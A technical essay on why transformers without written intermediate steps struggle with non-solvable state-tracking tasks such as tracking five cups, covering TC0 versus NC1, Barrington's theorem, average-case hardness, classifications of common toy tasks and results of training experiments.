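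A balanced formula with 1,024 inputs has depth 10, so its program has at most 4¹⁰ = 1,024² = 1,048,576 instructions. In general, a depth of c·log₂ n gives at most n²ᶜ instructions. Logarithmic depth therefore gives polynomial length, which is why the theorem covers exactly NC1.

All the instructions can look up their bits at the same time, so the translation has constant depth. The rearrangements must then be multiplied, but tracking one ball is enough to get the answer. A 5-cycle moves every ball, so the ball that started under cup 1 ends there only if the formula is false. Constant-depth circuits for the five cups would therefore solve every problem in NC1 at constant depth. Conversely, if TC0 and NC1 are equal, such circuits exist, because the five-cup task is in NC1.

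### Why the construction fails in solvable groups

In a commutative group, g and g⁻¹ cancel each other even when other elements stand between them. Every commutator is therefore the identity, so the switch cannot compute even one AND with commutators.

The car on the road with three stops can compute one AND. If s turns the car round and r drives it one stop, then srs⁻¹r⁻¹ = r⁻², which equals the rotation r because three stops bring the car back to where it started. Computing the AND of two such results would require two rotations whose commutator is not the identity, but rotations commute.

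S3 can still add one new bit at a time to a result, because s does not commute with r, but each added bit roughly doubles the program's length. An AND of 16 bits takes 98,302 instructions this way, compared with 256 for the balanced construction with five cups.

S4 allows one more level of nesting. Commutators of elements of S4 lie in A4, commutators of elements of A4 lie in V4, and V4 is commutative, so commutators of its elements all equal the identity. The group breaks down into counters in these same stages. In every solvable group, balanced nesting of commutators yields only the identity after a fixed number of levels, whereas formulas need more levels as their inputs grow.

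Taking commutators repeatedly never shrinks A5. Its commutators generate a normal subgroup, which must be A5 itself because A5 is simple and not commutative. In the earlier example, the commutator of the two 5-cycles is another 5-cycle, which can be used at the next level. Every non-solvable group contains a nontrivial subgroup generated by its own commutators, and a version of the construction works there.

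The failure of one construction does not prove that every other encoding fails. But solvable groups have constant-depth solutions, so if polynomial-length programs over a solvable group could compute everything in NC1, then TC0 would equal NC1. If the two classes differ, the solvable groups are exactly the ones with constant-depth solutions.

### Transformers as threshold circuits

This applies to transformers because they can compute no more than TC0 circuits can. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this for transformers with a fixed number of layers and internal numbers of O(log n) bits, where n is the number of input tokens.

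The small network at each position in a layer reads a vector of about c·log n bits, for some constant c. The vector has only about nᶜ possible values, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a complete table of the network's outputs. Attention adds up n numbers, which threshold gates can do at constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth, as does any fixed number of layers.

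A precision of log n bits is enough for one position to point to any other, but too little to store a long input in a single vector. This restriction matters because earlier proofs showed that transformers with unlimited precision and arbitrarily powerful sub-networks can carry out any computation. Practical networks use 16 or 32 bits, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision "far beyond what is practical to compute with".

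A model that reads its own output can escape the bound, but only if the text it writes gets longer as the input does. He and colleagues prove that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is still a TC0 circuit, so a model that always writes ten tokens before it answers has the same limits as one that writes none.

Transformers are fast to train because they process all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this parallelism is also the source of their limits, and that any equally parallel design would probably be restricted to equally shallow computation. They call this the parallelism tradeoff.

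### The theorem about non-solvable tasks

Liu and colleagues combine the two results in their fourth theorem. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with depth independent of T, width polynomial in T and precision of order log T can simulate any non-solvable semiautomaton for all sufficiently large T.

Suppose, for contradiction, that such transformers existed. The bound on transformers would then imply that TC0 circuits can compute the semiautomaton's state after any sequence of inputs. Even if some inputs overwrite the state, the semiautomaton's transformation semigroup contains a non-solvable group, and each element of that group can be produced by a fixed string of inputs. The circuits could therefore multiply long sequences of elements of this group. Barrington's theorem implies that they could then solve every problem in NC1, so TC0 would equal NC1.

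The smallest non-solvable semiautomaton has five states, not 60 as Liu and colleagues write. One example tracks the position of a ball under five cups. If the inputs are the even permutations of the cups, its transformation group is A5. A5 has 60 elements, so recording the whole arrangement of the cups takes 60 states. With fewer than five states, any group inside the transformation semigroup permutes at most four things, so it is solvable, because S4 and all its subgroups are. An experimenter can therefore choose between a task with five possible answers and one with 60, and both are equally hard in the sense of the theorem.

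Liu and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, and the networks need not resemble one another. Circuit families with this freedom can solve some problems that no computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal require uniformity, which means that a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any length, and they show that their transformers meet this requirement. For one trained network that has to handle all lengths, it is therefore enough to assume that the uniform versions of TC0 and NC1 differ, which is a weaker assumption than that the non-uniform versions differ.

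### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem applies only when n is "sufficiently large", and it doesn't give a length at which a particular network must fail. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may solve such problems easily when n is small. Since the pairwise method needs only eight layers for 200 swaps, the theorem cannot explain why a 30-layer model fails at that length. The explanation has to come from the model's training or precision.

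A wider network can also use fewer layers. One layer can combine b updates at once if it has a unit for every route a ball could take through b moves. For five cups, that means 5ᵇ⁺¹ units.

| Updates that each layer combines | Layers for 100 updates | Units at each position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 125 |
| 3 | 5 | 625 |
| 5 | 3 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 2 | about 49 million |
| 100 | 1 | about 4 × 10⁷⁰ |

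Requiring polynomial width rules out the last row as a general method, but the rows above it show how few layers a wide network needs at the lengths experimenters use. If b grows in proportion to log T, the width stays polynomial and the depth falls to about log T / log log T. For 65,536 updates, the network then needs 4 layers instead of 16, but almost 10¹² units at each position.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It implies that any constant-depth transformer fails on some long sequences, but Barrington's sequences are highly structured, and experimenters usually draw swaps at random. He and colleagues note that when a task is hard only in the worst case, a shallow circuit may still be right on all but a vanishing share of the inputs. Showing that random sequences are hard takes a separate argument.

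The theorem's most important limit for forcing step-by-step reasoning is that it rules out only constant-depth solutions. The pairwise method still solves every finite semiautomaton at logarithmic depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) strengthened this result by showing that highly uniform transformers whose depth grows as log n can recognise every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a finite-state machine can pick out. Earlier constructions needed an unconventional, non-uniform kind of transformer. Transformers of this depth can also determine whether two points in a network are connected, another problem that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve under standard conjectures.

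So no task with a fixed, finite set of states forces a model to take one step per input. Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, a model that keeps tracking five cups correctly as the sequences grow without limit must also grow in depth, but it may never compute most of the intermediate states. Tasks that require more depth than tracking five cups need a state that grows with the input.

### Is the assumption still open?

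Complexity theorists know very little about the limits of TC0. When Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that transformers cannot solve, they have to assume that uniform TC0 differs from NP, even though NP contains TC0, NC1 and thousands of problems that look far harder than tracking cups. One of the few unconditional results they cite is that the permanent is outside a strictly uniform version of TC0. The permanent has the determinant's formula without the minus signs, and computing it is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem.

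By late 2026, an assumption that had been safe for decades needed rechecking, because AI systems had settled many questions in complexity theory since August. OpenAI announced ten results that month. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) mentions one of them with the words "New circuit lower bounds?" and gives no details. *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, identifies it as a lower bound for the permanent. Computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least on the order of n² log log n operations in an arithmetic circuit, whose gates add and multiply numbers. Readers of the post replied that stronger bounds of this type had existed for other polynomials since the 1980s. The result applies to arithmetic gates and does not address threshold gates or depth.

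In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from that release, and none of their titles concerns TC0 and NC1. Two of the groups contain lower bounds for circuits of depth three and depth five, but TC0 allows any constant depth. The absence of TC0 and NC1 from the titles proves little about how hard the problem is, because the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to the blog post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

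The closest thing to a breakthrough on lower bounds came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. They showed that the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not carry over to ordinary circuits because arithmetic circuits could be much weaker. For example, deciding whether a depth-two circuit of ANDs and ORs can ever output 1 is NP-complete, whereas a fast randomised method can tell whether an arithmetic circuit of the kind in VP computes a nonzero polynomial. Even the Boolean counterpart would only show that certain counting problems have no polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)². That would separate classes well above NC1 but leave open whether NC1 equals TC0.

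One result that does concern Boolean circuits is a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. OpenAI's model established it in its proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) gives the bound as n times a power of log n. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the step from the model's formulation to Boolean circuits with two-input gates.

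This cannot separate TC0 from NC1 either, because element distinctness is in TC0. A circuit can compare every pair of items at once and combine the results with a single gate, which takes constant depth and about n² comparisons. Separating the classes would require a problem in NC1 that polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth cannot solve.

Several other results from these months might seem relevant. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the results on randomness and quantum circuits, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the result on satisfiability, and *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result on matrices.

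| Result | Subject | Why it leaves the assumption open |
|---|---|---|
| L = BPL | whether random choices help a computer with very little memory | uniform TC0 and NC1 both lie inside L |
| Parity is not in QAC0 | a class of constant-depth quantum circuits | parity, the switch task, is in TC0 |
| The exponential-time hypothesis is false | the running time of algorithms for satisfiability | it concerns total time on NP problems, with no limit on depth |
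| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | the number of operations in arithmetic circuits | both classes allow any polynomial size |

The exponential-time hypothesis shows the risk of relying on an unproven assumption. Theorists had used it since 1999 to derive many hardness results, much as Liu and colleagues use TC0 ≠ NC1, and in October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm. The results derived from it may still be true, but they are now unproven. A constant-depth circuit for the five cups would be a similar surprise.

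No widely reported result up to early December 2026 settles whether TC0 equals NC1, though a less prominent paper might. The September 2026 classification of A5 as a serial task by He and colleagues needs the same assumption as the theorem of Liu and colleagues. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the question either, since P and NP could differ even if TC0 and NC1 were equal. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where Fortnow doubts that anyone will see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson had written a week earlier that he felt a proof was not far off.

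Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that if a transformer trained on a problem that supposedly separates TC0 from NC1 generalises perfectly to harder instances, this hints that the problem is in TC0. For the five cups, this evidence would be weak, because the pairwise method could also explain the success.

If the classes turned out to be equal, every finite semiautomaton would have a constant-depth solution, and a non-solvable group would no longer guarantee that a task needs growing depth. Experiments with real networks might still give much the same results, because that depth could be enormous, as it is in the general construction for solvable semiautomata, and training would still have to find the solution.

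## Typical inputs and a classification of common toy tasks

If TC0 and NC1 differ, every constant-depth circuit for the five cups fails on some long sequence of swaps. But a circuit that fails on only one sequence in a billion would almost certainly pass a test on random sequences. To interpret a model's accuracy, an experimenter therefore needs to know how well the best constant-depth circuit does on the inputs in the test.

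### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues call this best accuracy the ceiling of the task, and use it to bound what a model can do once its chain of thought is gone. For them, a task consists of a correct answer y(x) for every input x and a probability distribution over the inputs of each length n. The ceiling is

shallow_n(d, s) = the highest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ

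The circuits have threshold gates and may use random bits. The definition fixes d and s first because a large enough circuit can answer every input of a given length from a lookup table. The ceiling is therefore informative only as n grows while d and s stay the same.

He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits gets every input right. The distribution of the inputs plays no role.
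- A task is average-case serial if there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, for every d and s, the ceiling is at most 1 − ε once n is large enough.
- A task is maximally serial if, for every d, s and k, the ceiling is at most the guessing baseline plus n⁻ᵏ once n is large enough.

The middle degree covers a very wide range. Suppose 99% of the inputs are sequences that change nothing, and the other 1% are random sequences from A5. A circuit that always answers "no change" is right a little over 99% of the time. The task is still average-case serial, because no constant-depth circuit can do much better. The highest accuracy such a circuit can reach is more useful to an experimenter than the degree.

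### One group, very different ceilings

The ceiling for the word problem of A5 can be almost 1 or 1/60, depending on the input distribution. He and colleagues consider a distribution in which all but a 2⁻ⁿ share of the sequences have at most three elements that differ from the identity. A constant-depth circuit can mark these elements, count the marks before each one to identify the first, second and third, and look up their product in a table with 60³ = 216,000 entries. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every constant-depth circuit still fails on some rare sequences, so the task is inherently serial even though its ceiling on this distribution tends to 1.

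More generally, a polynomial-size circuit can multiply about log n elements in one stage, so c stages are enough for (log n)ᶜ elements. But a small share of non-identity elements does not make the task easy on long sequences. If 90% of the elements are the identity, a sequence of length n still contains about n/10 other elements that the circuit has to multiply.

When all elements of A5 are equally likely at every position, the ceiling falls to the guessing baseline of 1/60, so the task is maximally serial. S5 is a little easier relative to guessing, because a constant-depth circuit can tell whether the product is odd by counting the odd permutations (those that take an odd number of swaps). That leaves 60 of the 120 possible products, so a guess among them is right 1/60 of the time, twice the baseline of 1/120. No constant-depth circuit does noticeably better, so S5 is average-case serial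 but not maximally serial.

More generally, if a constant-depth circuit can compute the product in some quotient of the group, its output is uncertain only within a coset, so its accuracy is one divided by the size of the coset. For example, the direct product of A5 with addition modulo 100 has 6,000 elements and a baseline of 1/6,000, but a circuit that adds up the numbers reaches 1/60. The ceiling equals the baseline only if the group has no solvable quotient with more than one element.

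| Group and inputs | Guessing baseline | Accuracy from the commutative part alone | Ceiling for long inputs | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60, uniform | 1/60 | 1 | 1 | none |
| A4 × C5, uniform | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 | none |
| A5, almost always at most three active elements | depends on the inputs | no better than guessing | tends to 1 | inherently serial |
| S5, uniform | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 | average-case serial |
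| A5, uniform | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | maximally serial |

The first two rows list solvable groups that He and colleagues use as controls because each has as many possible answers as A5. In A4 × C5, counting alone narrows the answer to four candidates, and finding the right one takes the further stages that solvable groups allow. The classifications in the last three rows depend on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

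### Why random products are as hard as the worst ones

The ceiling for uniform inputs from A5 follows from a theorem in cryptography. In *Shielding circuits with groups*, Miles and Viola (2012) rebuild a circuit to protect it from an attacker who can observe its wires while it runs. Any observation that reveals something about the computation would also help to compute a long product in an alternating group, so TC0 circuits cannot extract anything useful if TC0 and NC1 differ. As He and colleagues restate the underlying theorem, a constant-depth circuit behaves almost identically on random sequences from A5 and on random sequences that all have the same product, so its output reveals almost nothing about the product.

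Random inputs are so hard because anyone can disguise a given sequence as a random one. To disguise g₁, g₂, ..., gₙ, draw random elements h₀, h₁, ..., hₙ and replace each gᵢ with

hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

In the product of the new sequence, each of h₁ to hₙ₋₁ is next to its inverse and cancels. This leaves h₀⁻¹ y hₙ, where y is the original product. Multiplying by h₀ on the left and by hₙ⁻¹ on the right recovers y.

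For example, in addition modulo 10, suppose the original sequence is 7, 0, 0 and the random numbers are 3, 9, 4 and 1. The disguised elements are −3 + 7 + 9 = 3, −9 + 0 + 4 = 5 and −4 + 0 + 1 = 7, all modulo 10. They add up to 5, and adding the first random number and subtracting the last gives the original sum, 3 + 5 − 1 = 7. The sequence 3, 5, 7 looks like any other random sequence, although the original was mostly zeros.

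Now suppose a constant-depth circuit is right on 99% of random sequences. We can take any sequence, even one the circuit gets wrong, disguise it 11 times with fresh random elements, run the circuit on all 11 versions in parallel and undo the disguises. The probability that the majority answer is wrong is less than one in a billion. With enough repetitions, the combined circuit is right on every sequence, and its depth is still constant. So if no constant-depth circuit is right on all sequences, none is right on 99% of random ones.

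A majority vote no longer works when the accuracy is barely above 1/60, because one wrong answer may be more common than the right one. He and colleagues use the pattern of errors instead. If the circuit's answer to the disguised sequence differs from the true product by an element e, undoing the disguise turns this error into h₀eh₀⁻¹. Since e does not depend on h₀, each error has the same frequency for every original sequence, and the circuit can have these 60 frequencies built in. It tallies its answers over many disguises and chooses the product that would explain the tally.

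Only one product can explain it. If two could, multiplying every error by some element u other than the identity would leave the frequencies almost unchanged. The same would hold for every element huh⁻¹, because the random h₀ makes the errors e and heh⁻¹ equally frequent. It would also hold for all products of such elements, which form a normal subgroup. Since A5 is simple, this subgroup is the whole group, so all 60 errors would be about equally frequent. "No error" would then have a frequency of about 1/60, which contradicts the assumption that the circuit is correct more often than that.

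In S5, the same argument gives a weaker result when u is an even permutation. The products of the elements huh⁻¹ then fill only A5, so the frequencies need to be equal only within A5. This is consistent with the accuracy of 1/60 obtained by counting odd permutations.

The number of repetitions grows only polynomially, but it is still very large. For 100 elements and an accuracy one percentage point above guessing, the general bounds of He and colleagues allow about 3 × 10¹³ disguised copies. A real network that did slightly better than guessing at that length would not contradict these results. Miles and Viola's result also holds only for infinitely many lengths, and He and colleagues need a slightly stronger assumption to extend it to all sufficiently large lengths.

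### Swaps, single balls and resets

Experimenters often give a model single swaps rather than arbitrary permutations, but this hardly changes the difficulty. After 20 random swaps of any two of five cups, each of the 60 even permutations has a probability within 0.002% of 1/60. One can therefore replace each element of a random A5 sequence with a random block of swaps that has the same effect, and the result looks almost exactly like a random list of swaps. Making the blocks slightly longer as the sequence grows is enough to make the remaining difference negligible, so a circuit that did well on random swaps would also do well on A5.

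If every line contains exactly one swap, the number of lines determines whether the final permutation is odd or even, so the right baseline for the full arrangement is 1/60, not 1/120.

Counting gives no advantage when the task asks for the position of only one ball. Of the 60 even permutations, 12 move the ball from cup 1 to any given cup, as do 12 of the 60 odd ones, so knowing whether the permutation is even or odd leaves all five positions equally likely. A constant-depth circuit's guess is almost independent of the true product, so it is right about one time in five. By this measure, the S5 task is maximally serial when it asks for one ball's position, but not when it asks for the full arrangement.

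Inputs that overwrite the state can make a hard task easy. Suppose each line of the five-cup task has a 10% chance of being a reset, "put the ball back under cup 1". Everything before the most recent reset is irrelevant. Only about one in 38,000 long sequences has no reset in its last 100 lines, so a model rarely has to look back further. A constant-depth circuit can combine the swaps in the last few lines, up to a fixed multiple of log n, and looking back that far is enough for its accuracy to tend to 1 as the sequence length n grows.

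Random maps have the same effect. There are 3,125 ways to map five states to themselves, and most of them send two or more states to the same place. If each input is one of these maps chosen at random, all five starting states merge into one after about eight inputs on average. The disguising argument does not apply to random maps because it requires every input to have an inverse. An experimenter who wants random sequences to be hard should therefore use permutations and leave out resets.

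### Long multiplication

Many popular reasoning tasks have no fixed set of states, so the algebra of semiautomata does not directly classify them. One is long multiplication, which He and colleagues list among the problems in TC0, along with division and sorting, even though it looks like a clear example of step-by-step work.

The school method for multiplication writes one row for each digit of the second number and then adds the rows. In binary, each row is either zero or a shifted copy of the first number, so a circuit can produce all the rows at once. It must then add many numbers, and each column seems to need the carry from the column to its right first.

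A circuit can avoid most of that waiting by adding the numbers in blocks. For example, to add 614,738 + 309,265 + 758,197, it can cut each number into blocks of two digits. The right-hand blocks add up to 38 + 65 + 97 = 200, the middle ones to 47 + 92 + 81 = 220, and the left-hand ones to 61 + 30 + 75 = 166. The circuit can compute these sums at the same time because none depends on the others. For up to 100 numbers, a block's sum has at most four digits, so the sums of every other block fit side by side in one number without overlapping. Here the left and right sums form 1,660,200, and the middle sum stands for 22,000. The same method reduces the addition of up to 100 numbers to the addition of two.

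For n numbers, blocks of about log n digits work the same way, and threshold gates can compute each block's sum at constant depth. The circuit then adds the last two numbers, and each column in this addition does one of three things to the carry. Two digits that add up to 10 or more set it to 1, a total of 8 or less sets it to 0, and a total of 9 passes on whatever arrives. These three actions are the inputs of the memory unit from the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, so the carry into any column is the value set by the nearest column to its right that sets one. A circuit can find this value for all columns at once.

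People multiply in steps because they can keep only a few digits in mind at a time. Constant-depth computation is enough to multiply long numbers. A language model that gets long products wrong without writing anything down may not have learned the parallel method, or may have too few layers or too little width to carry it out.

### Following pointers and finding paths

In a k-hop task, each entry in a list points to another entry, and the goal is to find the entry reached by following k pointers from a given start. If k is fixed, k lookups are enough for a list of any length, so a five-hop task has a constant-depth solution.

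The pairwise method also works on a map of n entries instead of five cups. In each round, every entry copies the pointer of the entry it points to, which doubles the number of hops each pointer spans. A model therefore needs about log₂ k rounds to follow k hops, or ten rounds for 1,024 hops.

If k grows with the list, the task is at least as hard as tracking five cups, because a list of pointers can encode the swaps. The list has five entries for each swap, one per cup, and each entry points to the entry for the cup where the ball will be after the next swap. Following the pointers then tracks the ball. Pointer tasks with growing k therefore have no constant-depth solution if TC0 and NC1 differ, and lists that encode random permutations this way have a ceiling of 1/5.

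They may well be harder than the five cups. Following pointers takes only enough memory to store the current position, and the task is complete for L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. This means that every other problem in L translates into it. If L and NC1 differ, no NC1 circuit can follow pointers for arbitrarily many hops. A revised version of the cryptographic work, *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014), uses the assumption that they differ to protect circuits even from attackers with the power of NC1. NC1 circuits can track five cups, so this protection requires permutations of a growing number of objects.

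Graph reachability generalises the pointer task. Each node may have several outgoing links, and the question is whether any path leads from one given node to another. A circuit can start with the pairs of nodes that have a direct link. It then finds all pairs at most two links apart by trying every intermediate node simultaneously. Each repetition doubles the distance covered, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 nodes. With n nodes, each round takes about n³ simple operations, a billion in this example, but they can all run in parallel.

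Random graphs are usually a poor test of this ability. If each pair among 1,000 nodes has a 2% chance of being linked in both directions, the whole graph is connected in all but about two cases in a million, so a model that always answers "yes" would almost always be right. Even if the question asked for the length of the shortest path, that path would usually have only two or three links. An experimenter has to build graphs with long paths and make sure that "yes" and "no" occur equally often.

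### Circuit evaluation and P-complete tasks

A circuit-evaluation task gives a list of gates and some input bits, and asks for the output of the last gate. One line may read "gate 5 is gate 1 AND gate 2", and a later one may read "gate 6 is NOT gate 5". Going through the list in order takes one step per gate.

The pairwise method fails here because the state can grow with the input. If a circuit keeps 100 bits in use at a time, a table of the combined effect of several gates needs about 10³⁰ entries, one for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings of those bits.

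Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that circuit evaluation is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. One can turn any such computation into a circuit by giving each time step its own layer of gates, which computes the contents of memory from the previous layer's output. This translation is easy to do in parallel, so a very shallow method for evaluating circuits would give a very shallow method for every problem in P.

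The relevant assumption is that P differs from NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth at most a fixed power of log n. If it holds, no polynomial-width transformer can evaluate all circuits, even if its depth grows as (log n)² or (log n)¹⁰. Circuit evaluation is then serial in the stricter of the two senses in the literature, but the five-cups task is not.

It is also the safer choice for ruling out constant depth, because that requires assuming only that TC0 differs from P. This assumption follows if TC0 differs from NC1, but it could hold even if TC0 and NC1 were equal. None of the titles on Fortnow's list of OpenAI's October 2026 results concerns P versus NC.

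Even if P ≠ NC, evaluating a circuit might not require one step per gate. The assumption does not rule out a method whose depth grows as the square root of the number of gates, which would take about a thousand stages for a million gates. It also concerns only the worst case, and the disguising trick for groups does not carry over to circuits because AND has no inverse.

Randomly wired circuits are shallow. If each new gate takes its inputs from two random earlier gates, the longest chain of dependent gates typically grows no faster than about 5.4 times the natural logarithm of the number of gates, which is about 75 for a million gates. A model could evaluate the whole circuit in about 75 rounds by computing, in each round, every gate whose inputs are already available.

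The experimenter therefore has to build in long chains. The types of gates also matter. If all gates are XORs, which output 1 when exactly one input is 1, each layer is a linear map, and multiplying the matrices of neighbouring layers merges them into one. If no gate's output feeds more than one other gate, the circuit is a Boolean formula, and He and colleagues list formula evaluation in NC1. A long, deeply nested logical expression is therefore no harder in this sense than the five cups. The additional difficulty of circuit evaluation comes from results that many later gates reuse.

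### The common tasks compared

The table assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits and that TC0 differs from NC1. The last row also assumes that P differs from NC. The layer counts for the finite-state tasks come from Liu and colleagues. The last column describes correct answers on well-chosen inputs when the model writes no intermediate text.

| Task | Algebraic structure | Known shallow solution | What success without written steps would show |
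|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | C2 | one layer: count the flips | the model can count |
| Modular addition | C_n | one layer: add, then take the remainder | the model can add in parallel |
| Last written value | memory unit, no groups | one layer: find the latest write | the model can look up a position |
| Brackets with bounded nesting | aperiodic | two layers: find each bracket's nesting level, then the latest opening bracket on that level | the model can count and look up |
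| Gridworld | aperiodic | two attention layers: running counts, then the latest wall | the model can count and look up |
| Three or four cups (S3, S4) | solvable, not commutative | four or seven layers at any length | the model handles order, possibly without any sequential computation |
| Five cups (A5, S5) | non-solvable | about log₂ T rounds of merging | the model has enough depth for merging at that length |
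| Long multiplication | no fixed set of states; sums, and a memory unit for carries | constant depth: blocks, then carries | the model has a parallel method for sums |
| k-hop pointers | composition of maps on n entries | about log₂ k rounds; constant depth if k is fixed | the model has enough depth for doubling |
| Graph reachability | repeated squaring of the table of links | about log₂ n rounds | the model has enough depth for doubling, if the paths are long |
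| Circuit evaluation | state grows with the input; P-complete | no general method with depth a power of log n | on deep circuits, many stages that depend on one another |

A network with 30 layers is deep enough to merge a thousand swaps or hops. But no known general method would let it evaluate, without writing anything down, circuits whose longest chains have a thousand gates. If it succeeded, the experimenter would have to check, before concluding that it had found a new general method, whether the circuits were easier than they looked, for instance because most of the gates had no effect on the output.

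Parity moves to the opposite end of the scale if the network's numbers have a fixed number of bits. He and colleagues point out that such a transformer is no stronger than a constant-depth circuit without counting gates. On random inputs, these circuits output the correct parity with probability at most 1/2 plus a term that shrinks almost exponentially with n. The switch task is then maximally serial, and the proof needs no assumption about TC0 and NC1. But 32-bit numbers are precise enough for toy tasks, so the first row of the table is the better guide to what a trained model can do.

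## Training experiments with transformers that write no steps

Training may fail to find a constant-depth solution even when one exists. It starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce errors on examples, and it can stall far from a solution that could be constructed by hand. A network may also learn a task that has no constant-depth solution, as long as it has enough layers for the input lengths in the experiment.

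### Nineteen tasks at length 100

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 semiautomata, including counters, gridworlds, nested brackets and groups up to A5 and S5. The transformers followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each sequence had 100 random inputs, and the network had to output the state after each input in one forward pass. It was trained on at most about five million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

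"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" trained 20 networks for each task and depth, with depths from 1 to 16 layers, and reported the best of the 20. On all 19 tasks, including A5 and S5, the best network at some depth got more than 99% of the states right.

The score is the percentage of individual states predicted correctly, so a network that scores 99% still makes an average of one error per sequence. For shallow networks on the harder groups, the score mostly reflects correct predictions at the beginning of the sequence. The best one-layer network scored 7.9% on S5, about what it would score by predicting the first seven states correctly and guessing the rest.

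The table shows how many layers the networks needed to get at least 99% of the states right. For comparison, the pairwise method takes seven layers on every task at this length.

| Task | Constant-depth construction | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with nine cells | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parity (C2) | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Three cups (S3) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| A4 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Four cups (S4) | 7 | 13 | more than 16 |
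| A5 | none, if TC0 and NC1 differ | 7 | 8 |
| Five cups (S5) | none, if TC0 and NC1 differ | 13 | 16 |

The algebra explains part of this order. Tasks without groups were the easiest, and larger noncommutative groups generally took more layers. The quaternion group took six layers, while the symmetry group of the square, which also has eight elements, took three. This agrees with the theory, because only the quaternion group requires the full wreath product.

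But the layer counts in the table do not separate solvable groups from non-solvable ones. The solvable group A4 took more layers than the non-solvable group A5, although A5 contains a copy of A4. S4, which is also solvable, took as many layers as the non-solvable S5. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5 may have been easier to learn than A4 because its labels carry more information, with 60 possible states instead of 12.

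Networks with the same design and task also often reached very different accuracies when their random starting weights and training examples differed. For parity, the median network needed 16 layers to reach 99% accuracy, although one layer is enough in theory. Extra layers sometimes lowered accuracy. On a task with three independent switches, the best network scored 100% with five layers but only 80.6% with 16. In some runs, accuracy rose and then fell as training continued.

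### Enough layers for a hundred updates

The networks reached 99% on A5 and S5 only with seven or more layers, which is enough to combine a hundred updates by repeatedly merging them in pairs. Their success therefore does not contradict the theorem about non-solvable groups.

Transformers with six layers reached 98.8% accuracy on A5, even though six rounds of merging pairs cover only 64 updates. A wide layer can merge more than two updates at once, which would explain how six layers handled longer sequences. Liu and colleagues used only three permutations as inputs for A5, so there are 81 possible blocks of four inputs. A first layer that recognised these blocks would leave five rounds of merging pairs, enough for 128 updates.

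Liu and colleagues did not try to determine whether their networks used constant-depth or logarithmic-depth methods, and at length 100, accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. A 13-layer network that tracks five cups correctly may be merging updates in pairs, so its success is not evidence that the task has a constant-depth solution. The method is also unclear for the solvable groups. For A4, the networks needed ten layers, more than either the constant-depth construction or the pairwise method requires.

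### Unusual counts, longer sequences and missing labels

These results all come from test sequences drawn the same way as the training sequences. Liu and colleagues also changed the conditions and compared the transformers with an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network.

The transformers' errors on parity occurred on lists with an unusual number of flips. The training lists had 40 lines, half of them flips on average, and fewer than one in a billion such lists contains exactly two flips. The LSTM made no errors at any proportion of flips.

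The transformers did worse on unusually low totals than on unusually high ones. Liu and colleagues think the networks had linked totals to positions. In training, a total of two is common near the start of a list and almost never occurs at the end. When the researchers shifted the position numbers by a random amount during training, accuracy on low totals improved considerably.

The transformers trained on sequences of 40 inputs also lost accuracy quickly on longer lists of flips and longer strings of brackets, while the LSTM stayed perfectly accurate up to 128 inputs. Randomly shifting the positions helped here too, as did removing the position information, but neither fully restored the accuracy.

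Later experiments found this weakness in other transformers. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a transformer learned addition modulo 2 and modulo 6 up to the training length but no further. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer scored under 1% on swaps of five objects at eight times the training length. If every input is a swap, the baseline is 1/60, or 1.7%, so the transformer scored below it. Making the network bigger does not seem to help much. According to *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), larger transformers of fixed depth gain much less on longer sequences than networks that reuse their layers.

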